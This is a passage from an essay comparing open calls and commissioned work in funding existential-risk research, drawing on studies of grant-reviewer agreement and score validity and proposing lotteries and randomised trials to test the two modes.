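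The same reader acknowledged that secrecy could make favouritism easier, reduce accountability and reward people for socialising in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many potential regrantors live. He thought the Future Fund's open call had balanced this by giving strangers another way to seek funding. By then, however, the fund had no plans to repeat the call soon.

Anonymity probably protects regrantors from strangers' requests better than from friends' requests. People who work or socialise with a regrantor may learn about the budget anyway, while an agronomist in another country has no way to find out. Anonymity therefore spares regrantors some requests but makes regranting less likely to reach the outsiders it is meant for.

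One reader suggested that a regrantor could anonymously publish a description of what they want to fund, with a form for proposals, so that anyone could apply without knowing the regrantor's name. The funder could later publish the name next to each grant so that others could check for conflicts of interest. This arrangement would not protect regrantors who serve for several years, but it would answer most objections to a six-month trial like the Future Fund's. SFF lets each Speculator decide whether to be named, which is easier on the Speculators but allows those with the most to hide to stay anonymous.

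### Can researchers disagree with their funders?

A funder that chooses who gets money may also influence what the recipients conclude. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that much of existential-risk research relied on a "techno-utopian approach", a set of moral and technological assumptions that few people share. They wanted the field to separate these assumptions from its study of risk and to give a wider range of people a say. In a forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately worried that criticising leading figures in effective altruism would cost them funding. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

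Some readers replied that colleagues may have opposed the paper because they thought its arguments were weak. That is possible, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the private comments. Even if no funder ever punished a critic, fear could still affect research by discouraging researchers from writing critical papers, and nobody can count the papers that were never written.

A few cases suggest that critics can keep working in the field. Open Philanthropy published David Thorstad's review of the Carlsmith report, although he put the risk far lower than the report did. The 2021 Recommender wrote at length that effective altruism had captured most of SFF's round, and SFF later invited him back. Green-Lowe now works at MATS, for which SFF recommended $289,000 in 2025. But people who speak up may be those with the least to lose. Green-Lowe published his criticism after the funders had turned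 his organisation down.

Commissioned work seems more exposed to a funder's influence, because the funder chooses the question and may hope for a particular answer. But readers can see the question and object to it, as Soares and Lifland did with Carlsmith's. The funder can also promise in advance to publish whatever the researcher finds. If the researcher has other clients or a permanent job, a disappointed funder can do little beyond declining to hire her again.

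Repeat grants can create more pressure, even if the researcher chooses every question. Coefficient Giving typically starts with one or two years of support and then considers a renewal. An organisation that gets 80 percent of its income from one funder could lose most of its staff if that funder leaves. Its director can tell without being told which conclusions would be awkward, and she can avoid them by choosing a different topic without readers noticing. A commissioned researcher who depends on the same client for her next job faces much the same pressure, so dependence on one funder matters more than who set the question.

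SFF reduces this pressure somewhat by changing many of its Recommenders from round to round, though the money still comes mostly from Tallinn. Coefficient Giving could offer longer grants and give grantees a year's warning before it stops funding them. Having many other donors protects grantees less than it might seem to, because Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of those donors on AI safety. If a researcher falls out with its staff, the next donor she approaches may ask those same staff for advice.

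## Does either mode pick better research?

An open call gives a funder many applicants to choose from, but the funder knows most of them only from a short proposal. A funder that commissions work chooses among a few researchers, whose papers it may have read for years. Commissioning leads to better research if knowing a few candidates well helps the funder more than having many to choose from.

### Many candidates or better information

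In a simple model of the trade-off, the value of candidates' research follows a normal distribution and is measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. The funder can't observe value, so it gives each candidate a score. The correlation between score and value, ρ, is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they are perfect. If the candidates it picks have scores averaging i standard deviations above the mean, the expected value of their research is ρ × i.

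If an open call funds the top 4 percent of applicants, their scores average 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. With a ρ of 0.5, their research is worth 0.5 × 2.15 = 1.08 standard deviations more than the average candidate's. The best of five candidates scores only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a funder choosing among five people gains 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93, even with a ρ of 0.8.

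| How the funder chooses | ρ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Open call, top 4 percent | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| Open call, top 4 percent | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Commission, best of five average candidates | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Commission, best of five who start 0.2 above average | 0.8 | 1.13 |

The open call does slightly better in the first case, although its scores are much less accurate. It does worse if its ρ drops below 0.43 or if the five people the funder knows average at least 0.15 standard deviations better than the field.

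The funder's contacts may well be better than average, but they may also be more alike, perhaps because they trained in the same few places. If their research varies only half as much as the field's, picking the best of them adds about 0.47 standard deviations instead of 0.93. Their average would then have to be about 0.6 standard deviations above the field's to match the open call.

Commissioning is also harder to scale. A funder could make 68 grants at this standard from an open call with 1,700 applicants, as many as the Future Fund had. To fill 68 commissions by choosing the best of five people each time, the funder would need to know 340 suitable people well.

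The model treats each project's value as fixed, but grantmakers can raise it. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving saying he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising people or steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. If this help raised the value of a commissioned project by 0.2 standard deviations, it would more than close the gap between 0.93 and 1.08. Staff can give each candidate more help when there are five than when there are 1,700, though they can also help an open call's finalists.

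### How far do reviewers agree?

Nobody appears to have measured ρ for an existential-risk funder. Studies of ordinary science funding give some idea of its likely size, and data on how far reviewers agree can put an upper limit on it. The reliability of a score, R, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. In the standard statistical model, ρ can't exceed the square root of R. If R is 0.25, ρ is at most 0.5, and it will be lower if reviewers share mistaken ideas about what is valuable.

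Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers also differed in how many points they took off for a given number of weaknesses. An application's result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on its content.

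But the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Reviewers who can tell a sound crop model from a hopeless one may still disagree about which of several sound models is best. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) tested this with 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. The reliability of one reviewer's score was 0.34. Averaging the scores of n reviewers raises a reliability of r to nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which gives 0.61 for three reviewers. Using only the best-rated two-thirds or so of the applications reduced the estimated reliability to zero.

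Two other studies give figures between these extremes. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, 2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of which had won funding only after revision. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (*Why do reviewers disagree?*, 2026) collected nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders.

| Study | Proposals | Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Highest possible ρ |
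|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH, all eventually funded | 3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | NIH, full range | 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Four Norwegian funders | 3.5 to 4.7 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

An open call could therefore reach a ρ of 0.5 if it attracts both good and bad proposals and three or four people read each one. This is less plausible if one person does most of the reading. If the proposals are all fairly good, even three reviewers could barely reach the 0.43 that the open call needs to match commissioning in the model.

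More reviewers would help, but funders would need many. Forscher and colleagues estimated that NIH proposals would need 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Choosing more expert reviewers may not improve agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best, and more expert pairs agreed no more often. Specialists may disagree because each notices something the others miss, in which case their disagreement is informative.

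Discussion can also make a panel's judgement look more reliable than it is. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), Pier's team had several panels score the same applications. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Another panel would probably have reached a different view of the same application.

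Low agreement is common among grant reviewers, but some funders do much better. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found high agreement even before reviewers met.

### Do scores predict results?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it also matters how well their scores predict what projects achieve. The largest study of this covered more than 137,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each researcher's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to about 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers, and 19 percent fewer papers that were among the most cited of their year. The reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that a CV would not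 have shown them.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants from this study that had scored in the top 20 percent, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. A funder using the scores to choose half of these grants would have been expected to select 58 percent of the more cited half, compared with 50 percent by coin toss. Seventeen percent of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

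Both results can be right, because reviewers are better at telling good proposals from weak ones than at ranking the good ones. Fang and colleagues also could not adjust for the year of each award, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to older papers having had more time to collect citations. But even if better data doubled the 1 percent of variation that the scores explained, the scores would still be a poor guide to which good proposals are best.

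One percent of the variation corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1. In the model, funding the better-scored half of a group with that ρ raises average value by only 0.08 standard deviations. An open call gains much more by rejecting its weakest applications, so a funder should worry more about the quality of its first screening than about the exact order of its finalists.

### What is staff judgement worth?

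The ρ of 0.8 for commissioned work is an optimistic guess. On Forscher and colleagues' figures, even the average of twelve reviewers' scores could not exceed 0.71. Someone who has worked with a researcher knows things that a reviewer can't learn from a proposal, such as whether she finishes what she starts. But he may also like her or her kind of research. One analysis of NIH panels found that evaluators were both biased towards projects in their own area and better informed about them, and that the benefit of the information generally outweighed the harm from the bias.

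Staff who choose people by reputation may agree with one another without being right. In a study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the researcher, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants. Those counts don't show whether the next project is a good idea.

Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, where staff can overrule reviewers. They found that programme directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, which an average score would have hidden. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies usually rely on average scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone.

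The directors' choices changed which projects ARPA-E funded, but a preference for divisive proposals is not in itself evidence of better judgement. At the NIH, peer review was better than programme officers' discretion at identifying people who would stay active in science. The two agencies have different goals, so both approaches may be suitable. ARPA-E's directors chose from submitted proposals, so a funder can give its staff the same discretion within an open call, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets one Recommender back a project alone.

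*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of supporting biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants usually pay for a defined project and come up for renewal sooner. The HHMI group was 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and followed until 2006, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar records.

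HHMI's approach resembles invited support for a researcher's own agenda, but the study was designed to separate the effect of that support from the effect of choosing better people. Its results are therefore evidence for long grants with few conditions, which a funder could also offer to the winners of an open call. The matching may have been imperfect, because HHMI could have noticed promise that the scientists' earlier publications did not reveal. Some of their later success would then reflect good selection.

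### How much applies to existential-risk research?

The finding that reviewers are better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones probably applies to existential-risk research too, because its funders also receive applications of very mixed quality. Ranking the good ones may be harder for these funders than for the NIH, because they disagree about the problem as well as the solution. Reviewers of the Carlsmith report gave estimates of the risk from AI that differed by orders of magnitude, and reviewers who disagree that much are unlikely to agree on how much a study of that risk is worth.

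It is also much harder to see which projects succeeded. If a plan for feeding people after a nuclear war is never needed, nobody will learn whether it would have worked. Citation counts are a poor measure of success. The plan's main reader might be a civil servant who never publishes and so won't cite it. A less useful paper on a fashionable topic might get hundreds of citations from researchers who depend on the same funder.

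A poor measure of success makes good selection look worse than it is. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value of projects, and so does the funder's measure of results. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the correlation between scores and measured results will be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The funder might blame its reviewers when half of the problem is how it measures success.

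Selection can also look better than it is when the staff who chose a project later judge it, because they may repeat the mistake that led them to fund it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's call was partly open to this problem, because Open Philanthropy staff had helped with the call. A better judge would be someone who could have used the research. For example, an official might read a study of grain rationing without knowing who paid for it and estimate how much it would change her ministry's plans.

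### What can funders learn from their successes?

Funders often support their case by citing a small grant that led to something large. Hazell gives the example of the $250,000 grant to the students behind MATS. The first group had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with about 100 people. It accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

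This is impressive growth, and the grant came early enough that it may have made a real difference. But a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants would probably have many successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. To estimate its effect, MATS could compare its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected. That comparison wouldn't measure the effect of the grant, since another funder might have paid for the first summer.

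The example is also weak evidence for commissioning, because the students had already thought of the programme. It shows that a funder can do well by backing an unproven project early. Funders can also do this through an open call, as Fast Grants did with the SalivaDirect test.

A list of successes can't show which mode picks better research unless the funder also reports its failures. Suppose a funder makes 200 grants through open calls, six of which lead to important organisations, and 20 by commissioning, two of which do. Open calls produce three times as many successes, but commissions have a higher success rate, at 10 percent compared with 3 percent. If each commission took ten times as much staff time as an open-call grant, open calls would be the better use of that time.

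Hazell advises people considering a career in grantmaking to ask grantmakers for more evidence, because many of the successes he knows of are confidential. Confidential successes don't help outsiders compare modes, especially if failures stay confidential too. Without naming any grants, a funder could publish how many it made through each mode in a given year and how many met a target it had set beforehand.

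### How could a funder test the modes?

A funder could begin by following up with the applicants it rejects. Three years after an open call, it could ask every applicant, or a random sample, whether the project went ahead, who paid for it and what came of it. If most rejected projects got money elsewhere and did well, the funder is missing good work that other funders support. If the rejected projects never went ahead, it could ask an expert to judge whether the ideas still look worthwhile.

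Before approaching anyone about commissioned work, the funder would have to list the candidates it considered. Otherwise it would have no record of the rejected candidates to follow up, and staff may forget whom they passed over. The funder should also record searches that ended without a grant, because if a mode often fails to find anyone, judging it only by its completed projects would overrate it.

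The next step is to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, as the study of Dutch grants did. A funder can do this with old records, without changing how it makes decisions. This is harder for SFF, because its rounds have no single cut-off score and many applicants receive only part of what they asked for.

A partial lottery would give clearer evidence. The funder accepts the clearly strong applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. Suppose it has 300 applications and money for 30. Reviewers accept 15 outright and judge another 45 borderline, and the funder picks 15 of those at random. Because chance decided which of the 45 got grants, the funder can compare the later work of the 15 winners and 30 losers without worrying that reviewers picked the better people.

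Several researchers favour such lotteries for reasons other than evaluation. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20 percent of applications and fund some of them at random, which would save time. Fang and Casadevall make a longer case in *Research Funding*. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that Pier's team proposed something similar. They argue that reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, so a lottery would lose little, but they don't show that it leads to better research.

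The loss should be small if the borderline group is chosen well. If reviewers' scores within it have a ρ of 0.1, picking the best-scored third instead of a random third would raise the average value by only 0.11 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5, the difference is 0.55, which is a large loss. The funder should therefore randomise only among applications that its reviewers can't separate. It could also exclude anything that might be dangerous, such as a biosecurity project that would publish sensitive methods.

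One round would not be enough, because with 15 winners and 30 losers the funder would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the grants improved results by about 0.9 standard deviations. Four such rounds would lower that threshold to about 0.45. Some losers will also find money elsewhere, so comparing them with winners will understate the effect of having money at all. The funder therefore needs to ask applicants about other grants.

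These tests measure whether a grant helps and whether reviewers can rank applicants, but they don't compare an open call with a commission. To compare them, a funder could list 40 questions it wants answered and randomly assign 20 to a request for proposals and 20 to commissioning. Each question would get the same budget and deadline. People who could use the answers would judge the finished work without knowing how the funder had found the team. If the funder found no suitable team for a question, that question would count as a failure. The funder would also record the hours its staff and the applicants spent.

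Even this test could detect only a large difference, again about 0.9 standard deviations. A funder would need several hundred grants in each mode to detect a gap as small as the model's, between 1.08 and 0.93. Few existential-risk funders make that many, but several could use the same forms and scoring rules and pool their results. If they still could not detect the difference, they could choose between the modes on cost and speed.
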